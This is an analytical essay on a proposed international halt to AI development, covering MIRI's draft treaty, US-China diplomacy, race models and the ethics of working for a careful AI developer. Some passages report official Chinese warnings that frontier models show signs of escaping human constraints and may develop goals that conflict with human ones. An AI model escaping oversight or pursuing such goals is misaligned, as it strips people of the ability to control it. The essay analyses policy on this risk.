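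One of the draft's assumptions has weakened since 2025. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much AI research. They warned that if such models appeared, governments would also have to control what people did with finished models, which is harder to check and more invasive. By October 2026, AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. A halt that began now would have to stop people from using existing models to invent better training methods. Slow connections between chips would do little to prevent this, because the models would be running, not training.

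The draft's details may therefore be out of date, but that does not make a halt impossible. The technical body could limit how many copies of a strong model anyone runs, or require developers to keep records of what those copies do. Either measure would further limit the freedom to use today's AI, which the draft is meant to preserve.

### Concentrated power and authoritarian rivals

The harm Carlsmith most fears from a halt is a concentration of power. He sees less danger in national regulation, since an aviation regulator, for example, can ground aeroplanes without building any or owning an airline. There is no comparable neutral body between countries. Whoever is strong enough to stop everyone else may also build the next system, particularly if a single government enforces the halt with AI-powered weapons.

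Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company aligned a superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks alignment is feasible. The comparison hardly matters on MIRI's own view, because those people would not be able to control what they had built.

International control of a weapon does not have to end in world government. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* pointed out that people had raised the same fear about nuclear non-proliferation. Governments have mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a global dictatorship. But controlling AI research would probably intrude on more people's lives, because inspectors might have to question programmers about their ideas, while nuclear inspectors check material.

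Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian states. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead as one drawback of their plan. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Under the draft both countries stop, but the one ahead gives up more. China would also gain an equal vote over what American companies may train.

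Carlsmith thinks advocates of AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that losing the lead over China is a real drawback of a halt. If MIRI is right about alignment, the lead would only decide which country caused the catastrophe. But someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent has to worry that China's government might align a superintelligence and use it to rule the world permanently.

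### Safety research, and what happens if the halt breaks

Critics also worry that a halt would leave safety researchers with only weak models to study. This objection was stronger in 2023, when, as Amodei has argued, the best models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep running today's much stronger models, and researchers could modify them within the limit of 10^23 FLOP. Researchers could not test whether their methods work on anything much stronger, but MIRI thinks such a test could kill everyone.

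Carlsmith thinks a halt should allow more alignment research than that, including research by AI. Human experts are scarce and slow, so a few years of their work may not be enough. But an AI that can design better alignment experiments can probably design better training methods too. An inspector would have to tell alignment research from capabilities research, and developers would have a reason to describe their capabilities research as alignment research.

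Another fear is that chips and ideas would pile up during a halt, causing AI to leap forward when it ended. The draft partly addresses this by letting the council cap the number of AI chips produced each year, and through research bans that should keep people from storing up better methods. Carlsmith would lift the restrictions in steps, with new safety requirements at each level of ability.

Neither precaution helps much if the agreement collapses. The data centres would still be standing, and one with 100,000 H100s could pass MIRI's limit in three hours, though building a superintelligence would presumably take much longer. Scher and colleagues write that if the chips and the factories were destroyed, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose to keep the chips and factories because people benefit from existing AI. As a compromise, they suggest that the United States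 and China could each install switches in the other's clusters that would let it shut them off permanently. This would discourage cheating, but each country would have to accept that its rival could destroy a large part of its computing industry in a crisis.

### Do the governments have to be adequate too?

In 2017, Yudkowsky included Donald Trump among his examples of people who should not control an AGI. Trump is now president again, so his government would hold one of the council's two seats if the draft took effect today. Someone who thinks no company is fit to build AGI might reasonably ask why these governments should be trusted to prevent it.

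The best argument that governments could enforce a halt is that stopping a project takes less skill than building one. An official can count chips, measure a building's electricity use and shut down an illegal training run without knowing how to align an AI. Alignment mindset, one of Yudkowsky's six dimensions of adequacy, would matter much less to a government that only had to enforce the limits. That government would not need a two-year technical lead, but it would need enough money and power to make others comply.

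Some of his other requirements would still apply. The inspectors would see developers' code and data, so a careless or disloyal inspector could leak what a secret project needed. National leaders would have to resist ordering such a project themselves. And a government with permission to bomb foreign data centres needs some commitment to the common good, or it may use the threat of superintelligence as an excuse to attack a rival. The draft forbids members from using protective actions to seize territory or overthrow governments, but lets each member judge the evidence for itself before striking.

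Governments would also have to do better than they have with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel built them without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea joined, withdrew and built them anyway. The world has so far survived these failures, so "mostly well contained" is a good record for nuclear weapons. The same record with superintelligence would be useless if MIRI is right that the first failure kills everyone.

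So governments could run a halt with less technical skill than an adequate developer needs, but they would have to be very reliable. That reliability seems easier to measure and enforce than alignment, because most mistakes in running a halt can be corrected. If inspectors miss an illegal cluster for a month, its owners will probably not have built a superintelligence by then. Inspectors would have less time to find such a cluster as algorithms improve, which again favours a halt of a few years over one of several decades.

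### Who would let development resume?

The draft treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had been solving relevant problems for years and experts agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls against misuse and theft, and a globally monitored project that would proceed with due caution. Governments could add further conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. These conditions are suggestions, and the treaty text contains no test for whether they have been met.

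Ending the halt would require a unanimous vote of the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep it in place for as long as that country stayed in the agreement. Members outside the council could recommend changes but not vote on them. This rule would prevent one impatient government from ending the halt alone, but it would not help if both wanted to resume development for bad reasons.

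Alignment mindset becomes essential again here, because the council would have to decide whether a project was fit to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky doubted that people with ordinary caution could recognise the deeper kind. A global project also resembles the international Manhattan Project that he warned against in 2017. A halt would give governments time to find trustworthy leaders for such a project, but would not ensure that they used the time that way.

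Carlsmith identifies a more practical difficulty with resuming development. Within one country, a company could show its evidence of safety to a neutral regulator, which would keep the company's secrets from its competitors. An international regulator would employ Chinese and American experts, and each government would expect the other's experts to pass on what they saw. Those leaks would help any secret projects still running. The countries could share everything, but the leading country would lose its advantage. They could also agree to a halt with no provision for resuming, but Carlsmith thinks fewer governments would sign it. He hopes AI-assisted verification or better institutions might solve the problem, but he does not claim to have a solution.

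Carlsmith also warns against demanding something like a mathematical proof of safety, because people die while they wait for a technology that might have saved them. He recounts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that, for people alive today, the best delay is generally a few years at most, even if the initial risk from superintelligence is very high. The best delay depends on how quickly waiting reduces the risk.

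Carlsmith estimates that the average person has about a 0.75 per cent chance of dying each year, and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is about 0.1 per cent. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, and the first year of a halt lowers the risk from AI by 2 percentage points, waiting that year is clearly worthwhile. If the tenth year lowers it by only 0.3 points, someone who counts only people now living should want to resume development, while someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation should still wait. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and expects at least a few years of delay to be worth it.

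Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to use the halt to make people smarter would need more than a few years. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop it and the enhanced people would have to grow up or adapt before doing the work. Copying human brains into computers might be faster with help from AI, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. If he is right about both the enhancement and the algorithms, MIRI needs the halt to last longer than anyone could be confident of enforcing it.

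### Signs from Beijing and Washington

The most common objection to a halt is that governments will never agree to one. In 2025 Scher and colleagues conceded that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree. Carlsmith also regards political will as the main obstacle, but he thinks people judge it too much by today's politics and too little by how AI may transform the world. He adds that the United States and China might each prefer to hold back if they expected the other to do so.

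His view has some historical support. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments and scientists have given up promising technologies more often than people realise, partly because undeployed technologies are easy to overlook. It does not conclude that restraint would be easy for AGI, or even desirable.

By late 2026 Chinese officials and journals were openly discussing loss of control. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried Anthropic's researchers. On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also said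 that AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, and could even threaten human survival.

jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. But the essay may express the journal's view without signalling a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), an extract on the journal's website, recommends firm red lines and human control while leaving industry room to experiment. It would begin international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, and it opposes imposing one model of regulation on every country. All of that is compatible with the early stages of MIRI's path and hard to reconcile with the last ones.

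The *Qiushi* essay also blames repeated export controls for the loss of trust between the great powers. MIRI's draft might help here, because it would normally let members buy AI chips from one another. China could get more chips for running existing models in return for not training new ones, though it is unclear whether it would want that bargain. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Chinese companies seem to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

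Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November and said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short account adds little detail. At best, this resembles the joint declaration that begins MIRI's path.

Both countries are also working on laws of their own. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng. In the United States, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get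 approval before releasing an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

The power to block a dangerous model is narrower than a halt, because officials would have to judge each model. MIRI's proposed halt would forbid large training runs before anyone knew what they would produce. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to MIRI's approach. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. With that power, the United States could more easily keep its side of an international agreement. But the bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

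## How backing a developer affects the race and the chances of a halt

The US and Chinese governments are more likely to accept a halt if each believes the other would keep to it, and AI companies' actions affect those beliefs. A careful company that attracts customers, engineers and investors can make its rivals hurry and give its own government a reason to keep racing. But it can also warn politicians that the technology is dangerous, with more authority than most campaigners. Alexander wants careful companies to win if there is a race but would prefer no race at all, so even he has to ask whether backing such a company makes a race more likely.

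### When each side would rather hold back

Carlsmith illustrates the problem with two countries that could each build superintelligence. One believes there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it builds first and a 60 per cent chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the risk is 10 per cent. The winner of a race dominates the world, if anyone survives. If neither rushes, the outcome is somewhere between what the two countries want.

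If the rival is going to rush, the country has a strong reason to rush too, since winning lowers the risk by ten points and gives it the future it prefers. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 per cent to 50, and winning may not be worth that. Each country may then prefer restraint if the other shows it, and rush only if the other rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. People often see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Carlsmith replies that they have overlooked the case in which the rival holds back.

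To illustrate with invented values, suppose the country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, and a world in which neither rushed at 0.75. If both rush, each is equally likely to win. Multiplying the value of each surviving world by the chance of survival gives the country's expected payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
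| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The country does best by matching its rival. It should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than about 46 per cent likely to hold back too. This is why Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling. If officials on both sides keep saying that the other will obviously defect, they may lower each other's estimates below that threshold.

With these figures, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the country values a world led by its rival at less than about 0.11. It also becomes one if the country believes its own engineers could build superintelligence with less than a 32.5 per cent risk, because it should then rush even against a rival that holds back. So a careful developer that convinces its government that the risk is only 20 per cent removes the government's reason for restraint, which makes a race more likely, even if the developer is right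 and the race would be safer.

Carlsmith adds that some leaders may fit neither game. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush regardless of what others do, and would not want even a mutual slowdown. Such a leader needs evidence of the danger more than reassurance about the other side.

### Leads and the number of competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

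A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays when

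*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader therefore cannot exceed a safety level of Δ/*e* without provoking the runner-up to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI has a 20 per cent chance of working. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance rises to 40 per cent. The model gives all teams the same enmity, but this calculation uses the runner-up's, so a leader can be more cautious if its closest rival fears its victory less.

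More competitors make the race more dangerous, because the best two teams are then usually closer in capability. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formula to teams that know each other's capabilities, which are drawn at random between 0 and 2.

| Number of teams | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 23% |
| 3 | 53% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% |

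In the model, a third team adds about 11 points to the risk at high enmity and 9 at low enmity. Both figures are close to the ten-point difference between the two countries in Carlsmith's example, so someone who founds a new company to be more careful than the existing ones might do no good overall. But extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, because then only weak teams take chances, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

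In the race model, the danger also rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and the same range of capabilities, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their models' loss figures to help developers agree on limits. Judging by the race model, publishing these figures could make the race more dangerous if no agreement follows.

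Every team in the model skimps on safety when that is to its advantage, and no team can propose a halt. A team that insists on more safety than its lead allows loses to a less careful one, so its good intentions do not make the first AI any safer. This applies even if Anthropic's staff care about safety for its own sake, as Amodei would say they do.

### How much of a halt's chance is worth giving up

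The following calculation is the author's illustration, using Carlsmith's three risks. Let *q* be the chance of a halt if worried people put all their effort into it, and let *d* be the amount by which backing a careful developer lowers that chance. A halt leaves a 10 per cent risk of extinction. If it fails, the careful developer builds superintelligence first if people have backed it, with a 50 per cent risk. If they have not, the rival builds it first, with a 60 per cent risk. The overall risks, in per cent, are

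without backing: 10*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 60 − 50*q*

with backing: 10(*q* − *d*) + 50(1 − *q* + *d*) = 50 − 40(*q* − *d*)

Backing a developer gives the lower risk when *d*, the amount by which backing reduces the chance of a halt, is less than (1 − *q*)/4, where *q* is the chance of a halt without backing. If *q* is 50 per cent, the risk without backing is 35 per cent. Backing would reduce the risk to 30 per cent if it left the chance of a halt unchanged, but that advantage disappears if backing lowers the chance by 12.5 percentage points.

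If the careful developer's own risk is 59 per cent instead of 50, the limit is (1 − *q*)/49, or about one percentage point at *q* = 0.5.

| Chance of a halt without backing | Largest acceptable loss if the careful developer's risk is 50% | Largest acceptable loss if it is 59% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All 10 points | 1.8 points |
| 20% | All 20 points | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 12.5 points | 1.0 point |
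| 80% | 5 points | 0.4 points |

Someone who thinks a halt has at most a 20 per cent chance should back the 50 per cent developer, even if doing so rules out a halt. A person can therefore prefer a halt to every other outcome and still reasonably work for a less ambitious goal. The same reasoning supports backing the 59 per cent developer only if the chance of a halt is about 2 per cent or less.

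Mowshowitz thinks that people's opinion of Anthropic depends on what they care about most and what they think would be enough. If the problems of AI are hard but within reach of Anthropic's approaches, he considers the company great. If they are much harder than that, he thinks things look grim for everyone. The second and third columns of the table roughly represent those two possibilities. Supporters and critics can agree on how much Anthropic harms the prospects for a halt and still disagree about whether to support the company.

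The calculation favors backing a developer because it assumes that support decides who builds first, when one engineer or donor changes that only slightly. Suppose the careful developer has an even chance of beating its rival, a halt also has an even chance, and an engineer who joins the developer raises its chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points. Joining then lowers the overall risk only if it reduces the chance of a halt by less than about 0.011 percentage points, a ninth of the developer's gain.

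It also assumes that backing a developer does not make the race more dangerous. If a faster pace raised the careful developer's risk from 50 to 55 per cent, the acceptable loss at *q* = 0.5 would fall from 12.5 points to 5.6.

### Does a careful developer make a halt less likely?

Nobody has measured *d*, and it might be negative. If it is, backing the developer would also help the halt, and the two would not conflict.

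The best reason to think that backing a developer could make a halt more likely is that politicians listen to people who build AI. The extinction statement that the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2023 helped make MIRI more hopeful about governments. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had spoken in favor of a pause, provided that several well-resourced developers in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions". MIRI quoted Anthropic in its appeal to readers that month, and a quote from a small company that had stayed away from the frontier would have been less useful.

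This evidence has limits. Altman and Hassabis also signed the 2023 statement, so warnings can come from companies that few people would call the most careful. Anthropic also doesn't have to act on its promise until the others agree, which Fortune thought was unlikely because three of the main companies were planning to sell shares. Still, in a stag hunt, each side needs a believable promise that the other will stop if it does.

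Anthropic has also explained why others might not believe it. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes its warning that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". Anthropic adds that a developer that carries on while others pause could take the lead. This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. The warning is a good argument for verification, but a politician who opposes a halt could also quote it.

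A careful company can also make the danger seem less urgent. Soares describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon's resignation, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares is a critic of Amodei, who may simply have said what he believes. But viewers are likely to find this more reassuring from the head of a company known for its caution than from someone who dismisses the risk altogether. Such reassurance could hurt the chances of MIRI's treaty a good deal, because the treaty depends on leaders being frightened.

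The effect on China is harder to judge. In a post on AI leadership, Anthropic hopes that democracies can "secure a commanding lead" by 2028 and so avoid a neck-and-neck race with the Chinese Communist Party, and it supports export controls for this purpose. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a long lead makes the leader safer, but greater enmity from the runner-up cancels some of the benefit. The *Qiushi* essay's complaint that export controls have damaged trust suggests that they do increase enmity. Vitalik Buterin objects that the careful companies' plan is equivalent to an openly nationalist one, since in both, the good side builds powerful AI before the bad side can. A Chinese developer that thought itself the good side could use the same argument.

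Anthropic's existence alone probably does not explain much of China's effort, because OpenAI and Google would be at the frontier anyway. Someone who takes a job at Anthropic therefore does less to provoke China than someone who lobbies for American dominance. CA23, however, infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use its lead to work on alignment, and then complete the intelligence explosion and gamble on a "pivotal act". Anthropic has not announced such a plan, and Amodei denies that the company aims to rush ahead. But if officials in Beijing believed that this was the plan, they would have a strong reason to get there first or to sabotage the project.

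Talent and money can intensify the race even if nobody intends it. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, writes that Anthropic's share offering made hundreds of people millionaires. Those who still hold shares would presumably lose money in a halt, as would outside investors. Some may spend part of their wealth on safety or even on campaigning for a halt, but a company with many shareholders will find it harder to recommend that its business stop growing.

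Anthropic's recruiting may do less harm than it seems. Amodei asks recruits who had offers from rival companies to tell those companies why they chose Anthropic, and these recruits would probably have worked on frontier AI anyway. Recruiting does more harm when Anthropic hires someone who would otherwise have worked on arms control or independent safety research, or when its reputation makes a worried engineer comfortable about joining the race.

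### How much time a lead would buy

Supporters of a careful developer hope the developer can use its lead for safety work if a halt fails, but public tests suggest it may not have one. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reported the index scores for 24 April 2026 as 158 for OpenAI's best model, 157 for Google's and 156 for Anthropic's. The website had confirmation only for Anthropic's score, so small differences may mean nothing.

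Epoch AI equates eight points on this index with about four months of progress at the rate seen since January 2026. At that rate, Anthropic was about a month behind OpenAI. CA23 forecasts a lead of less than a month, which is quite believable for a company that was in third place in April.

Unreleased models could change which developer is ahead. According to a post on Redwood Research's blog, Anthropic's best internal models probably sped up its engineers more than OpenAI's sped up theirs. A reader doubted this, having found OpenAI's public models better at difficult engineering, though Claude worked longer without stopping. If well-informed people disagree about who is ahead, a company can hardly be sure how long it can wait without falling behind.

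The gap between the United States and China is probably longer. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and publishing them helps other developers catch up too.

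Other measures make the gap look smaller, but they are harder to convert into a time lag. Caixin Global (2026) reports Stanford's finding that the best American and Chinese models differ by only 2.7 per cent in performance. When models score near a test's maximum, a small percentage difference can hide a large difference in ability. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with American models on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published. Kimi beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot chose the tests, which may favour Kimi, so its losses are stronger evidence than its wins.

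At two index points a month, a developer's rivals would close an eight-point gap in four months. If AI doubled the speed of their research, as METR estimates it roughly has at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, they would close it in two months. If only the leader had such AI, its lead could grow instead. A careful company therefore has a reason to keep its strongest research tools secret, although secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what it is doing.

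Estimates of the delay from waiting periods suggest that these leads would leave little time for precautions. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model of takeoff to estimate that a developer that waits 60 days before using each new frontier model for research would reach superintelligence about four months later. A 14-day wait, the length Anthropic has adopted, would cause a 37-day delay.

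If these figures hold for a company acting alone, even the 14-day wait would use up more than the month of lead that CA23 expects Anthropic to have. A 60-day wait would use up an average American lead over open-weight models and more than half of the average lead over China. Neither wait comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, let alone the many years that Lifland thinks necessary. A developer could still do useful work in a month, such as rerunning tests or fixing a known fault, but it would have little time to try a new approach to alignment if the old one failed.

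Racing for a lead can also destroy it because, as Carlsmith points out, if everyone hurries to gain time for safety later, nobody may gain much. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* expresses doubt that the company's strategy makes sense unless it really expects to be ahead of more dangerous developers. The post also predicts that when the time came to slow down, somebody would point out that an authoritarian rival was still training, and managers would struggle to find harmless work for all their capabilities researchers. So a company might have a lead at the critical point and fail to use it to slow down.

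### When people can do both

Alexander fears that campaigning for a unilateral stop will ruin the fallback plan. Mowshowitz argues that much of the work Alexander assigns to either the fallback or a global pause helps both, although each activity helps one more than the other. Convincing company leaders that alignment is hard mainly helps the fallback, but it also makes them more likely to support a pause. Teaching politicians about the danger mainly helps a pause, but it can also produce laws that make a race safer.

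Under a halt, governments need to check what happens inside data centres to catch violations, and in a race, the same checks let companies that have promised to slow down trust one another. Better protection of model weights preserves a careful developer's lead and stops thieves from restarting development during a halt. Published alignment research can help whoever builds the first superintelligence, as long as it does not also help everyone build it sooner.

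People also differ in what they can do well. A gifted alignment researcher who would be a poor lobbyist takes little from the campaign for a halt by working at Anthropic, so *d* is close to zero for that choice. A former diplomat who joins the company to win government contracts may take a lot. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated how to divide money and effort between the two aims. They revised their statements in response to each other until both were ready to publish, and their positions ended up much closer. This makes sense if each aim still has valuable undone work that takes little money or effort, because dividing resources between the aims then achieves more than putting everything into one.

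A developer can reduce the conflict by making its support for a halt specific. Anthropic has said it wants other well-resourced developers to stop on the same terms. It could name those developers, say what evidence it would accept that they had stopped, and ask Congress for the power to enforce the terms. Irving's conditional pause and the American pause that Lifland wants before negotiations would go further by giving rivals something to match. In the stag-hunt example, either pause would help if it raised the rival's trust above 46 per cent. If it did not, the company or country that paused would lose some of its lead.

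Backing a careful developer conflicts most with seeking a halt when that developer is winning. The developer then has the best chance of making the first superintelligence safer, and its agreement to a halt would be most valuable to everyone else. But it also has the most to lose by stopping, and its leaders may trust their own methods enough to prefer a race. Supporters who want a halt would do well to get a public commitment to one, with terms that outsiders can check, while the company still needs their help.

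## Is it right to help build the least dangerous version?

Some critics would refuse to back the most careful developer even if it lowered the risk of extinction. They think it is wrong to help build something that may kill everyone, or they distrust an argument that every company in the race can make about itself. Scott Alexander's October post against SURA, the demand that careful companies stop even if nobody else does, started a debate about this that ran into December 2026.

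### The exchange

Mowshowitz replied on 2 November that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally tell everyone else to stop too. He called this the obvious first answer and wrote that anyone who carries on needs "a damn good reason". He says he is not a deontologist (someone who holds that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results), but he thinks this work looks wrong by deontological standards.

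Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, joined the debate on 28 November. He compared Alexander's fallback plan with a social media post by an American technology entrepreneur that he found domineering and jingoistic. Buterin admitted that Alexander's plan sounded much wiser, but he objected that both justify racing to build powerful AI on the grounds that "we are the good guys".

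Buterin was particularly disappointed because he had learned the opposite lesson from Alexander, whom he has admired since he was a teenager. In the 2010s Alexander praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right, unlike violence, which works equally well for good and bad people. Buterin regards racing for powerful AI as the opposite of this ideal. He blames a shift towards what he calls "small-coalition" thinking among people who work on AI in the San Francisco Bay Area, though he says he has only medium confidence in his argument.

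Alexander answered that a mutual pause was still his first choice, though he accepted that even the careful companies might fail to agree on one. If bargaining fails, he wrote, people should not press the better side to "unilaterally surrender". He reasons the same way elsewhere. He votes for Democrats as "the lesser of two evils", although he thinks both American parties lie constantly. He hates war but would not ask Ukraine to give up. He would like every country to disarm but would not ask one to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He stays on Twitter, which he thinks is terrible, because otherwise "bad people would dominate the public square".

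On 3 December Pace offered four comparisons of his own. In one, Mexico's drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should "reward the second militia" or arrest its members too. Another comparison applies the same structure to countries that stockpile enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction. In a third, a social media platform called TwitBook is killing its users, and some people build an equally deadly rival, FaceSpace, which they plan to make safe once everybody has joined. In the last, Pace imagines working at an AI safety company that decides to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's and "slightly smarter about safety".

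### Do the analogies fit?

Alexander's examples are a good reply to anyone who thinks a danger goes away when the better side withdraws. But none of them involves a large risk that the better side's victory would kill everyone. Another AI company may well also speed up the race, whereas another Democratic candidate doesn't make an election happen sooner.

Ukraine also differs in that Russia has already invaded. Alexander says he defends the lesser evil only when bargaining fails. It is not clear that bargaining over AI has failed, since the American and Chinese governments began to talk about guardrails only in November. He could reply that a company that waited until the talks collapsed would have no lead to use. That is true, but it means the fallback plan requires careful companies to race during the negotiations, which may make them harder.

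The nuclear example comes closest in scale, but a country can deter its enemies with bombs it never uses, while a careful company must eventually run and release its AI for the fallback plan to work. A company that stops development can also keep the models it has, so asking it to stop is like asking a nuclear power not to develop a bigger bomb. Some people who oppose unilateral disarmament would accept that.

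Pace's examples have weaknesses too. In the first two, the government has already dealt with the worse group. Alexander would presumably arrest the second militia as well, because a government that can stop everybody has achieved something like his mutual pause. It is harder to say what a citizen should do if the government can stop neither group and the cartels are a month from the capital. The social media example comes closer to the fallback plan, in which the company gets ahead first and makes its product safe later. But Pace makes FaceSpace as deadly as TwitBook, which removes the difference Alexander cares about. The doomsday device has no purpose except destruction, while AI could also do a great deal of good.

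The following example may have fewer of these faults. Several companies are each developing a contagious vaccine that would spread by itself and either protect everyone from most diseases or kill everyone. The most careful company's version has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and its nearest rival's has a 60 per cent chance. Governments could close all the laboratories but have not. A virologist who joins the careful company makes survival more likely, but if her company finishes first, she will have helped to release a vaccine with an even chance of killing everyone. Many people would tell her to go to the police instead. If the figures were 1 per cent and 20 per cent, and the police had refused to act, many would be grateful to her. So people's moral reactions to the case also depend on how dangerous the careful company is.

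### A constraint on taking part

Mowshowitz's objection concerns what a person may do, even if someone worse will do it if they refuse. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed such a case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, can take a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will get the job. Someone who judges acts only by their results has to say that George should accept. Williams thought this overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do.

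Such a constraint may be absolute, or it may allow exceptions when enough is at stake. Mowshowitz's version allows them, since he asks for a very good reason. Alexander's defenders can point out that constraints usually stop us from sacrificing some people for others, such as killing one patient to give her organs to five more. With AI, the people who bear the risk also get the benefit. If the careful company's victory lowers everyone's chance of dying from 60 per cent to 50, each person is better off and might agree to it.

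But nobody has asked them. A surgeon needs the patient's consent for a risky operation, even if it is the patient's best chance. The patient can also ask about other treatments, and a halt might be much less risky than letting either company proceed. The company also gains money and influence from building AI. Soares asks whether it changes the moral question "if you get paid billions of dollars along the way".

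It is also unclear who counts as taking part. An engineer who trains the next model plainly does. A researcher who tests it for deception may be more like a chemist who develops antidotes in George's laboratory, although her work may also help the company sell the model. SURA tells both to resign. Someone could accept Mowshowitz's constraint but apply it only to the engineer.

### A rule for everyone

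Buterin's argument draws on the Golden Rule and Immanuel Kant. He wants people to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. If every company that considered itself the most careful tried to win the race, nearly every company would race, since few founders consider themselves careless.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave money to OpenAI early on but fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business, according to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. He then invested in Anthropic to promote safety. People who are now disappointed with Anthropic could give the same reason for founding another company.

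Alexander's full position does better on Buterin's test than the fallback plan does alone. His rule is roughly "pause if the others will, and otherwise don't leave the race to someone worse". If everyone followed it and trusted the others to do so, there would be a pause, just as there would be if everyone followed the rule "stop, whatever the others do". The two rules lead to different actions only when some people follow neither, and we can't use Buterin's test to choose between them in that case because it assumes that everyone follows the rule.

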